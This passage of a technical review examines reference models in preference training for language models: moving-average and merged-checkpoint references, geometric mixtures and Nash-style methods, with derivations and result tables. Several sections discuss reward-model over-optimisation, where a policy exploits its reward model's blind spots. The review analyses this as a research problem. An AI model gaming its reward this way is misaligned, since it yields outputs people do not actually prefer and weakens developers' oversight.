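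A fixed reference has α = 0 and a limit of 2. The moving average lowers the limit, to 1.99 in this example and to 1.4 at α = 0.6, so it can't stabilise a run whose learning rate or β is too high. Even when the lag is stable, the policy can keep drifting from the SFT model. The condition guarantees that the policy stays within some distance of its reference, but the reference can keep moving away from the SFT model for as long as the reward pushes it.

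To check the condition in practice, developers need an estimate of λ_max. Zhang and Ba show that it can't exceed the average squared length of the gradient of log π_θ(y|x), which is easy to measure. With their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.001, plain gradient steps would become unstable only if λ_max reached about two billion. However, they trained with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient, so the real limit could be very different.

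### How the penalty changes the direction

The same equations show where the policy goes once the lag has settled. Setting the lag equal before and after a step gives

δ = lr·g / (α + lr·β·λ)

The reference moves by αδ at each step. Since the lag is constant, the policy must move by the same amount:

movement per step = lr·g · α / (α + lr·β·λ)

Without a penalty, the policy would move by lr·g. The moving reference multiplies this by a factor that depends on the curvature, so it slows the policy most in the directions that change its outputs most. A fixed reference also restrains those directions most, but it eventually stops the policy in every direction, at a distance of g/(βλ). The table compares the two for α = 0.01 and a constant reward gradient.

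| lr·β·λ | Speed with a moving reference, relative to no penalty | Final distance with a fixed reference, in steps of size lr·g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 11 |

In the most sensitive of these directions, a policy with a fixed reference stops after moving the equivalent of 11 unpenalised steps. With a moving reference, the policy has moved the equivalent of about 109 unpenalised steps after 1,000 steps and is still moving.

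Suppose the reward pushes equally hard along two directions, with lr·β·λ at 0.01 and 0.09. Without a penalty, the policy moves at 45 degrees to both. With the moving reference, it moves five times as fast along the less sensitive direction as along the other, so its path lies 11 degrees from the less sensitive direction. With the fixed reference, the final displacement lies about 6 degrees from that direction. The constant pull on the weights described earlier would leave the path at 45 degrees, because it shrinks movement equally in every direction.

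In directions where lr·β·λ is much larger than α, the policy moves by about αg/(βλ) per step, regardless of the learning rate. Dividing the gradient g by the curvature λ gives the natural gradient, the direction that gains the most reward for a given small change in the policy's outputs. In these sensitive directions, a moving reference therefore slows training and also makes plain gradient steps behave like natural-gradient steps.

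The formula also predicts that halving α has the same effect as doubling β, since either change turns the factor into α/(α + 2·lr·β·λ). Ramé and colleagues had seen this in WARP, where lowering α to 0.005 and raising β to 0.2 each slowed training and marginally improved the balance between reward and KL divergence, to a similar degree.

But a direction counts as sensitive only if moving along it changes the policy's answers to the training prompts. A change that damages translation, for example, but leaves those answers alone has near-zero curvature in this calculation, so the penalty barely slows it. A fixed KL penalty also misses such changes, but interpolating the weights back towards the start reduces them, which is a good reason for WARP to include both a KL penalty and interpolation.

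The derivation assumes that the reward gradient and the curvature change slowly. In a real run, the reward gradient changes and may fall to zero. If it does, the lag also falls to zero and the policy settles at a maximum of the reward, in line with Xiong and colleagues' argument about updated references.

### Tests with checkable answers

Zhang and Ba added a moving-average reference and a more precise estimate of the KL divergence to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards with the group's average. They based rewards on questions with known answers rather than on preferences, so the policy had much less opportunity to exploit errors in the scoring.

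They recommend α = 0.01 with a refresh every 10 training iterations, roughly equivalent to α = 0.001 at every iteration. The reference eventually trails the policy by about 1,000 iterations. After the first 1,000 iterations, the starting weights still make up 37% of the reference. It moves much more slowly than WARP's reference, and a short run would end before the lag levelled off.

For mathematics, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 40,000 problems. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, was 44.6% before training, 50.8% after ordinary GRPO and 53.9% with their method. The corresponding averages over six test sets were 43.0%, 50.3% and 52.8%. It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the moving average. They credit the two changes together in the abstract, but the moving average alone in their discussion of the experiments.

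The policy also solved more problems than the GRPO policy when it had 16 attempts at each. Zhang and Ba suggest that a moving average helps stop the gains from fading as the number of attempts grows, the way they did in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

A second set of experiments separates the two changes. Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, to answer questions using a search engine. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one document.

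| Method | HotpotQA | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving-average reference | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| Moving average and new estimate, reverse KL | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Moving average and new estimate, forward KL | 45.8% | 42.3% |

The full method raised HotpotQA accuracy by 16.1 points, from 29.7% to 45.8%. The moving average accounts for 4.8 of those points, or 30%, and the new estimate for the other 11.3. The split is almost the same for the seven-dataset average. Zhang and Ba report that a moving average still beat a fixed reference with the new estimate, so its benefit doesn't depend on the noisier method.

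Standard GRPO estimates the KL divergence at each position from the single token that the policy wrote. Zhang and Ba instead calculate it exactly for the 32 most probable tokens at each position and sample one more to represent the rest. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), weights tokens by the policy's probabilities, and the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), weights them by the reference model's.

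They show that the standard estimate already has the gradient of the forward KL divergence on average. The method in the last row of the table therefore has the same average pull towards the reference as the moving average alone, with much less noise. They also halved the learning rate for the forward version. That probably isn't the main cause of the difference in results, since a reverse version at the original rate did equally well after they added a term that moves some probability away from the top tokens. This reverse version reached 45.6% on HotpotQA and 42.5% on average.

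Zhang and Ba also ran WARP on this task, where it averaged only 10.6%, far below ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to the noise that WARP's penalty adds over a long chain of reasoning and searches. WARP subtracts the log-ratio for the whole answer from the reward, so each token's update includes a penalty for how far all the later tokens depart from the reference, whereas Zhang and Ba penalise each token only for its own departure. WARP also differs from their method in other ways, and the task is unlike the conversations WARP was designed for, so the result is better evidence about long answers than about moving averages.

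Separately from α, they found that training all the weights stably required a KL penalty. Training collapsed without one, so they kept a small positive β. A moving reference then needs no extra memory, since any KL penalty already requires a reference model.

### A test with simulated preferences

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters while collecting preference labels, instead of collecting all the labels first. A much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, provided the labels in place of people.

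For an answer y_1 and an alternative y_2 to the same prompt, their rule changes the policy in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) · ∇log π_θ(y_1|x) − β · Σ ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

p is the probability that y_1 beats y_2, according to a reward model trained during the run. The reference is a moving average of the policy, and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The penalty uses the forward KL divergence and applies to each token separately, as in the best version in Zhang and Ba's experiments. ε is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge.

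They apply the rule to each pair in both orders. Adding the two reward terms gives

(p − ½) · [∇log π_θ(y_1|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_2|x)] + ε · [∇log π_θ(y_1|x) + ∇log π_θ(y_2|x)]

The first bracket is the same as in the DPO gradient, but its weight depends on the reward model instead of on the policy's log-ratios. The weight therefore doesn't shrink as the policy learns the pair, and the moving average doesn't affect it. The second bracket raises the probability of both answers, which works against DPO's known tendency to make both less probable during training.

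The best version of the method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional one that used 200,000. The moving average can't explain this, because the conventional baseline also pulls its policy towards a moving average, with the same penalty. The difference comes from ε and from how the newer method gathers and uses its labels. The same simulator provided the labels and judged the final answers, so the comparison wouldn't show whether a policy had learned to give answers that the simulator rates higher than people would.

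When Asghari and colleagues trained online without ε, the policy improved for a while and then its performance fell sharply. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the fall but produced a worse policy than training with ε. Their rule still includes the moving-average penalty when ε is removed. If the failed runs used that rule, as the paper's description implies, the moving average was not enough to keep training stable.

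## Does a reference built from several checkpoints limit accumulated error?

A moving-average reference gradually drifts away from the SFT model. An alternative is to save copies of the policy (checkpoints) at several points in training and average them into the reference. This is mainly used in iterative preference training, where mistakes from one round can affect all later ones.

### How errors pass from one round to the next

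In iterative DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs. The cycle repeats, typically with new prompts. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that generating and labelling the answers is expensive, but the gains can be large. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), repeated rounds raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6%.

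Each round's policy usually becomes the next round's reference, which amounts to a hard update between rounds. The definition of the log-ratios shows what this carries over:

log(π_θ(y_c)/π_θ(y_r)) = log(π_ref(y_c)/π_ref(y_r)) + (h_c − h_r)

The left side is the policy's own margin between the two answers, and DPO widens only the last term. The policy therefore starts with a larger margin when the reference already has the right preferences. *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents this as the benefit of updating the reference. In its experiments, using the policy from the first step as the reference instead of the SFT model raised the reference's average margin from −38.6 to −25.1.

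A reference that has learned from a wrong label has the opposite effect. Suppose that β = 0.1, and that round one moved the policy's margin on one pair from 0 to −5 because of a wrong label, and on another from 0 to +5 because of a correct one. Round two continues from this policy, with correct labels for both pairs. Their gradient weights at the start of the round depend on the reference:

| Reference in round two | Weight of the wrongly learned pair | Weight of the correctly learned pair |
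|---|---|---|
| Round-one policy (hard update) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Equal average of the SFT model and the round-one policy | 0.562 | 0.438 |
| SFT model | 0.622 | 0.378 |

The policy's errors still show up as differences from an older reference, so training concentrates on correcting them. But if round two wrongly reverses the label of the correctly learned pair, that pair gets the larger weight, and the older reference makes the policy unlearn it faster.

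Errors also pass from one round to the next through the training data. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that iterative DPO on a model's own answers makes the answers much longer, and suggests that reward models are poor at ranking answers that are so similar. *CREAM* (2024) warns that a model that labels its own answers can pass on its biases, and gives less weight to rankings that differ from those of the previous round's model.

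Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how much of a trait passes between training rounds through the data and how much through the model. They gave Qwen3-4B a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran several rounds of DPO, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the original. The trait usually grew stronger when each round started from the latest model and used it as the reference. It mostly did not when each round started from the original model and used that as the reference, even though the chosen answers still came from the previous round's model. The rounds were small, with 40 to 160 pairs each in the main runs. The results show that more of the trait passes through the model than through the data, but they don't show how much of this is due to the reference, because the starting point and the reference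 always changed together.

A merged reference can't help with errors in a reward model that developers retrain between rounds. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a policy that exploits its reward model's blind spots and so produces training data that reinforces them. Standard training leaves out the term for the policy's influence on the reward model's future weights, and this term is the same whether the reference is fixed or is the previous policy.

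### Learning how much of each checkpoint to keep

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build each round's reference from all the earlier checkpoints:

θ_ref = w_0θ_0 + w_1θ_1 + … + w_kθ_k

θ_0 appears to be the SFT model, since round two would otherwise have only one checkpoint to merge. The weights w come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. Fu and Xue freeze the checkpoints and train only these few numbers, by minimising

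−log σ(β[log π_ref(y_c|x) − log π_ref(y_r|x)]) − λH(w)

averaged over preference pairs. The first term favours mixtures that make the chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. H(w) = −Σ w log w is the entropy of the weights, which is largest when they are equal, so the second term discourages relying on a single checkpoint.

Setting the derivative to zero shows how λ works. If g_t is the rate at which the first term changes as checkpoint t's share grows, the solution satisfies

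w_t ∝ exp(−g_t/λ)

If one checkpoint's g_t is 0.1 lower than another's, it gets 2.7 times as much weight when λ = 0.1. It gets about 22,000 times as much when λ = 0.01, and only 1.2 times as much when λ = 0.5.

The first term resembles the DPO loss, but it uses raw log-probabilities instead of log-ratios. Long answers have low raw probabilities because they contain more tokens. Kim and colleagues measured an average margin of −38.6 for their SFT model. If β is 0.1, as in the DPO stage, a pair with that margin has a gradient weight of 0.98, while a pair with a margin of +38.6 has a weight of 0.02. The merging weights therefore depend mostly on pairs whose preferred answer is longer, which could favour checkpoints that have learned to write long answers.

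### What the average keeps

An identity that Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, use for merging pre-training checkpoints shows what such a reference contains. If d_1 and d_2 are the weight changes from the first two rounds, the reference for round three is

θ_ref = θ_0 + (w_1 + w_2)d_1 + w_2d_2

With equal weights, the reference keeps two thirds of the first round's change and one third of the second's. Whatever the weights, it never keeps more of a later round's change than of an earlier one's, so an error from the first round is the hardest to remove.

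Averaging shrinks useful changes as well as errors. Suppose each round adds the same useful change plus an independent random error of a fixed size. After two rounds, the latest policy has a signal-to-noise ratio 2/√2 = 1.41 times that of a single round. The equal average of the three checkpoints has a ratio of 1/√(4/9 + 1/9) = 1.34 on the same scale, which is slightly worse. Successive checkpoints share their early errors, so averaging them doesn't cancel errors the way averaging independent models does. It helps only if later rounds are worse than earlier ones, or if a reference that lags behind the policy is useful for another reason.

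One such reason is that averaging ties the model more closely to the SFT model. Under the first-order approximation used earlier, three rounds at β = 0.1 give an effective coefficient of 0.055 with equal averaging and 0.033 with hard updates.

### Results with a tenth of the labels flipped

Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. They used 10,000 of the chosen answers for SFT and 12,000 pairs for DPO with β = 0.1. After each round, the policy wrote new answers to the training prompts, and a reward model, UltraRM-13B, ranked them to make the next round's pairs. Fu and Xue flipped 10% of the labels at random in every round.

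The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The last column uses prompts from UltraFeedback, which none of the models had trained on.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| Plain average as reference | – | 62.4% | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Learned weights (TPMM-DPO) | – | 62.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

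All three methods share the first round, because the only reference available then is the SFT model. By round three, the plain average is 4.0 points ahead of iterative DPO, and the learned weights add another 4.7. With about 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the 8.7-point gain from learned weights over iterative DPO is well beyond chance. Iterative DPO's fall from 61.5% to 59.7% could be chance by itself, but its win rate on the unfamiliar prompts fell from 57.4% to 51.1% at the same time.

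Answer length doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a separate length-corrected comparison with GPT-4.1-nano's own answers, iterative DPO fell from 28.7% to 23.4% between rounds two and three, while TPMM-DPO reached 38.8%.

The entropy term matters considerably. At λ = 0, the weights collapsed onto a single checkpoint and the win rate was 63.0%. The win rate peaked at 68.4% with λ = 0.1 and fell to 64.8% with λ = 0.5, where the weights were almost equal. Fu and Xue chose the best value of λ from this comparison, so the headline result is probably slightly too high.

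They also tested rDPO, a version of DPO whose loss corrects for the rate of flipped labels. It reached 65.9%, and 57.9% on the unfamiliar prompts, so it achieved most of the improvement without merging.

UltraRM's scores fit the same pattern, at 0.589 for iterative DPO in round three and 0.681 for TPMM-DPO. This is weak confirmation, because UltraRM also supplied the labels for rounds two and three. But iterative DPO's score fell from 0.621 in round two to 0.589 in round three, whereas a policy that had learned to exploit UltraRM should have scored higher. The late decline therefore doesn't look like ordinary over-optimisation of the reward model.

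### The gain without added noise

Fu and Xue explain the improvement as protection against label noise that builds up over the rounds. They repeated the experiment with different shares of flipped labels:

| Labels flipped | Round 1, both methods | Iterative DPO, round 2 | Iterative DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
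| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

Randomly flipping a share p of the labels multiplies the average DPO gradient at the start of training by 1 − 2p. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, and no way of building the reference can restore it. We should therefore expect little or no gain there, and the gain in round three was only 1.1 points. At 70%, the labels point to the worse answer on average, so a method that followed them more effectively would score lower. TPMM-DPO's smaller loss suggests that it held the policy back.

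The top row is hard to explain by noise. Without any flips, iterative DPO improved in every round, so there was no late decline to prevent, yet TPMM-DPO still finished 6.9 points ahead, more than its lead at 30% noise. The labels can contain errors even without added flips, because people disagree about which answers are helpful and UltraRM makes mistakes. But if these errors caused the whole gain, adding more should have widened the lead, at least at first, and it rose only to 8.7 points at 10% noise before shrinking.

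Label noise probably explains part of the gain. With no flipped labels, TPMM-DPO's round-three improvement over the SFT model (its win rate minus 50) was 1.5 times that of iterative DPO. The ratio rose to 1.9 with 10% of labels flipped and 2.8 with 30%. If merging had multiplied the improvement by only 1.5 at 10% noise, as it did with clean labels, the gain over iterative DPO would have been about 4.8 points instead of 8.7. So roughly half of the headline result is unrelated to flipped labels.

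The rest may come from how the reference's lag affects the pair weights. A tighter tie to the SFT model could also help when the data is clean. When Xiong and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 in their mathematics experiments, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83.9% to 81.7%, despite a reliable reward. Keeping the SFT model as the reference in all three rounds would test both ideas, because that gives the longest lag and the tightest tie, but Fu and Xue don't include that comparison. They also don't say where each round's policy starts. If it starts from the merged reference, merging changes the policy directly as well as the loss.

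These results all come from one 3-billion-parameter model, one source of training data and a small judge. The gain is large enough to take seriously, but it could easily depend on the model.

### Starting each round from an interpolation

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of starting each round of reinforcement learning. In their interpolated version, each round starts from a mixture of the last round's starting point and its final policy:

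θ_start,next = (1 − α)θ_start + αθ

The rule comes from WARP, whose last stage interpolates back towards the starting weights. The KL penalty is measured from the new starting point, so this is also a soft update of the reference, once per round. Expanding the formula for the third round gives

θ_start = (1 − α)²θ_SFT + α(1 − α)θ_1 + αθ_2

which is a weighted average of earlier checkpoints, as in TPMM-DPO, but with fixed weights. At α = 0.5, the SFT model and the first policy each make up a quarter, and the second policy makes up half.

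Wolf and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled the answers in place of people. They trained a much smaller proxy reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). The gold model also scored the trained policy's answers, so they could measure over-optimisation directly as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards.

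The weak penalty made over-optimisation severe. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model exceeded about 200. Runs that continued from the latest policy did worst. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth.

Interpolation did better and improved steadily from round to round, but restarting from the SFT model gave the best trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, especially when the proxy reward model trained on the labels from every round so far. Interpolation also failed to recover the seeds that had over-optimised most, which makes sense because any positive α carries some of the over-optimisation into the next round. It worked better with a 160-million-parameter proxy than with a 70-million-parameter one, probably because a better proxy leads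 to less over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues think interpolation might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

Restarting loses relatively little in this experiment because the reward model retains what was learned in earlier rounds. In Fu and Xue's experiment the reward model never changes, so only the policy and its answers preserve progress between rounds. The two results are therefore compatible, but Wolf and colleagues' ranking is a good reason to include a restart from the SFT model in any test of merged checkpoints.

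### Averaging independent SFT models

A reference can also combine models from separate training runs. In *SALSA* (presented at a workshop as *Model Soup for Better RLHF*), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the same pre-trained model twice on the same data with different random seeds. They use the equal average of the two SFT models as the reference for PPO and start the policy from one of the two.

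Unlike successive checkpoints, independent runs have partly independent errors, which averaging can reduce. But both runs share the errors in the training data, so averaging mainly removes the effects of the random seed. SALSA has only one round, so it doesn't test whether errors accumulate.

Chegini and colleagues found that the averaged model earned a higher reward than either SFT model before any reinforcement learning. SALSA uses this averaged model as the reference, so the KL penalty pulls the policy towards a higher-reward model from the first step. Normally the policy starts at its reference, where the penalty and its gradient are zero.

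The new reference also allowed a much weaker penalty. SALSA worked best with β = 0.01, a value that made ordinary PPO produce gibberish. The PPO baseline used β = 0.2. The table gives SALSA's wins and losses against that baseline, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with ties in brackets.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29–21 (110) | 102–62 (335) | 477–447 (1,075) |
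| Mistral 7B | 30–24 (105) | 109–65 (326) | 497–401 (1,102) |
| Gemma 2B | 37–14 (109) | 154–117 (229) | 174–147 (1,660) |

SALSA won more often than it lost in all nine comparisons, and a sign test gives p < 0.05 in five of them, including all three on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts. But the baseline, PPO, was weak. On Arena-Hard, it beat the Llama 2 SFT model only 58 to 52, with 387 ties, and its results with the other two models were just as close. The win rates also don't include the averaged model without reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how much PPO added to the benefit of averaging.

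The averaging itself seems to matter. In tests with Mistral 7B, using only the second SFT model as the reference was worse than ordinary PPO, with a win rate of 43% when ties count as half. Penalising the distance from each SFT model separately did not beat PPO either. With Llama 2 7B, adding a third SFT model to the average raised the win rate further.

Stronger penalties caused an unusual failure in which the policy's answers shrank towards zero length. An empty answer has no KL divergence from any reference. An ordinary policy starts out identical to its reference, so it has no penalty to reduce, but a SALSA policy starts some distance from its reference and can reduce the penalty at once by writing shorter answers.

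## Is averaging weights the same as averaging output probabilities?

The merges described so far average two networks' weights. A geometric mixture leaves both networks unchanged and averages their log-probabilities instead:

log π_mix(y|x) = (1 − γ) log π_θ(y|x) + γ log π_ref(y|x) − log C(x)

C(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging output probabilities, but the two give similar results when the models' weights are close. Mixtures of output probabilities are much easier to analyse, so they help explain what weight averaging does.

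### Where the two agree

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so averaging log-probabilities has the same effect as averaging logits. If the logits were linear in the weights, the network with averaged weights would produce exactly the averaged logits, so interpolating the weights would give the geometric mixture for each token.

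Real networks are not linear. Write d = θ − θ_ref and expand each logit z around the reference to second order. The first-order terms cancel, leaving

z(merged weights) − averaged z ≈ −½ γ(1 − γ) · dᵀHd

where H contains the logit's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The gap is largest at γ = 0.5, where it is an eighth of dᵀHd. Halving the weight change cuts this gap to a quarter but only halves the change in the logits, so the approximation works best after short, gentle training.

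The mixture also links merging to β. If training reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Mixing it with the reference gives

π_mix ∝ π_ref · exp((1 − γ) r/β)

which is the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/(1 − γ). A mixture with γ = 0.5 therefore does the same as training with twice the β. A negative γ corresponds to a smaller β, which fits Zheng and colleagues' view that extrapolation helps when the original penalty was too strong. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, cite a 2024 method, DeRa, that mixes an aligned model with its SFT model while generating text, so that developers can adjust the strength of alignment without retraining.

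This result concerns the probabilities of whole answers, but models generate one token at a time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that mixing each token's probabilities gives a different distribution from mixing those of whole answers. Suppose two models are each equally likely to begin an answer with A or B. After A, they agree completely. After B, one gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. An equal token-level mixture starts with A half the time. The whole-answer mixture starts with A 62.5% of the time, because it gives more weight to openings after which the models agree. Averaging the models' weights approximates the token-level mixture.

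### Geometric and arithmetic mixtures

An arithmetic mixture averages the probabilities themselves. For two models that give two tokens probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the equal mixtures are:

| Mixture | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The difference grows when one model puts nearly all its probability on one token. If the first model gives (0.999, 0.001), the geometric mixture gives the second token 0.03 and the arithmetic mixture gives it 0.25. In a geometric mixture, either model can nearly rule out a token by giving it a probability close to zero.

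Gan and Zhu compared the two on 500 Chinese school mathematics problems. They mixed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with an SFT model that had learned the required answer format. The table shows the percentage of answers that were both correct and in that format.

| Share of the SFT model, γ | Geometric | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 17.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 50.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 55.6 | 47.2 |
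| 0.6 | 47.6 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 39.8 |

The sudden rise in the arithmetic column probably comes from always choosing the most probable token. When the two models put nearly all their probability on different tokens, the arithmetic mixture picks the token from whichever model has more than half the weight. The geometric mixture's choice also depends on how close to 1 each model's top probability is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, γ = 0.4, and the original model gives one token a probability of 0.99 while the SFT model gives it 0.0001. The arithmetic mixture gives that token 0.59 and picks it, but the geometric mixture gives it 0.28 and picks the other token.

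### Two penalties are one

The geometric mixture also appears when an objective has KL penalties towards two models. Call the models π_0 and π_1 and the coefficients β_0 and β_1. Let β = β_0 + β_1 and γ = β_0/β. Writing out both divergences gives

β_0 KL(π ‖ π_0) + β_1 KL(π ‖ π_1) = β Σ π · [log π − γ log π_0 − (1 − γ) log π_1]

The last two terms in the bracket are the log of the unnormalised geometric mixture. Let C be the sum of π_0^γ · π_1^(1−γ) over all answers, and let G be the mixture after division by C. Then

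β_0 KL(π ‖ π_0) + β_1 KL(π ‖ π_1) = β KL(π ‖ G) − β log C

C doesn't depend on the policy π, so the two penalties together have the same gradient and optimum as a single penalty towards G with coefficient β_0 + β_1. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the identity for any number of models.

If both penalties are instead forward KL divergences, with the reference as the first argument, the same steps give the arithmetic mixture.

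### Tying the policy to its start and its present

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on the two-penalty identity. Standard PPO training restrains the policy in two ways. A KL penalty ties it to the starting model, π_0, and clipping limits how far each update can move it from the current policy, π_t, which generated the latest answers. He, Qu and colleagues argue that these restraints increasingly conflict, because the policy has to stay near both models. As π_t moves away from π_0, the region near both shrinks and may exclude policies with high rewards.

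They propose a penalty of βγ towards π_0 and one of β(1 − γ) towards π_t. By the identity, these are equivalent to a single penalty towards the geometric mixture of π_0 and π_t. They first added it to PPO on a helpfulness task, where win rates against the starting model rose from 80.9% to 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with it. Clipping therefore did no harm here, which counts against the argument that it hinders training.

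The formula for the optimal policy suggests a different explanation. If each round reaches its optimum, the next policy is

π_next ∝ π_0^γ · π_t^(1−γ) · exp(A/β)

where A, the advantage, is an answer's reward minus the average for its prompt. The policy stops changing when π_next = π_t. With fixed rewards, solving for that point gives

π ∝ π_0 · exp(A/(βγ))

This is the optimum for an ordinary penalty towards π_0 with coefficient βγ. Regularising towards the current policy affects how fast training reaches this optimum, but does not change the optimum itself. With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, values that appear in the paper's ablations, the final coefficient is only 0.005. Under a soft update, the starting model's share instead fades, and the effective coefficient falls towards zero.

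The policy may do better partly because its tie to the starting model is much weaker. He and colleagues partly address this by plotting reward against KL divergence, where both modified versions of PPO beat the original. The equivalent plot for their main method is less informative because it shows divergence from the mixture, which follows the current policy and is therefore easier to stay close to.

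The main method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), replaces reinforcement learning with weighted SFT. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training maximises the average of

(π_0(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^γ · exp(A/β) · log π_θ(y|x)

The first two factors are fixed weights. They come from dividing the formula for π_next by π_t, because the answers are samples from π_t. An answer gets more weight if its reward is high, and less if the current policy has become much more likely than the starting model to write it.

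In practice, the weights may be close to either zero or their cap. DAR divides advantages by their standard deviation and caps the combined weight, and a cap of 20 worked best in tests. At β = 0.05, the reward factor alone reaches 20 when an answer is 0.15 standard deviations above average. At one standard deviation above average, it is about 485 million, so the starting model's factor lowers the capped weight only if the current policy's log-ratio exceeds about 170. This may be why results changed little with β. Lowering γ had a clearer effect, improving performance but lengthening the answers. At γ = 0, the answers became needlessly long and 8% never ended properly.

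He et al. trained Qwen2-7B with rewards from a 72-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DPO on the policy's own answers | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

DAR's lead over GRPO is large for summaries, moderate for helpfulness and negligible for harmlessness. DAR also came first on all three tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and different judges, and again gained most on summaries. The regression form seems to account for much of DAR's advantage. A reinforcement learning version with the same two penalties collapsed during training, and the modified PPO varied more between random seeds.

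### Playing against a mixture

Munos and colleagues use the mixture as an opponent. They train a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which is the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. This equilibrium exists even when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no single reward score can represent.

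A policy that trains only against itself may chase such a circle for ever. Nash-MD (for "mirror descent") instead plays against a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference. Each step is

π_next ∝ π_mix · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix))

where η is the step size, τ is the coefficient of the KL penalty and the reference's share of the mixture is γ = ητ. Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π_Nash ‖ π_next) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_Nash ‖ π_t) + 2η²

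so each step removes a fraction ητ of the distance to the equilibrium, apart from a small error. If η shrinks at the right rate, the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The latest policy itself converges, so developers don't need to store or average earlier ones. The proof treats every answer's probability as a separate adjustable number, which no neural network can do.

For language models, they use ordinary gradient steps with a KL penalty towards the reference, which they justify with a version of the two-penalty identity. A policy's divergence from itself has zero gradient, so at the start of a step, a penalty towards the mixture has γ times the gradient of a penalty towards the reference. They choose γ separately from η and τ, and mix probabilities one token at a time.

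Nash-EMA replaces the mixture with a single network whose weights are a moving average of the policy's weights. Munos and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies. They tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The table shows how often each policy beat one that trained against itself (γ = 0).

| Opponent during training | Win rate against self-play |
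|---|---|
| Mixture, γ = 0.125 | 59.2% |
| Mixture, γ = 0.25 | 50.4% |
| Mixture, γ = 0.375 | 54.5% |
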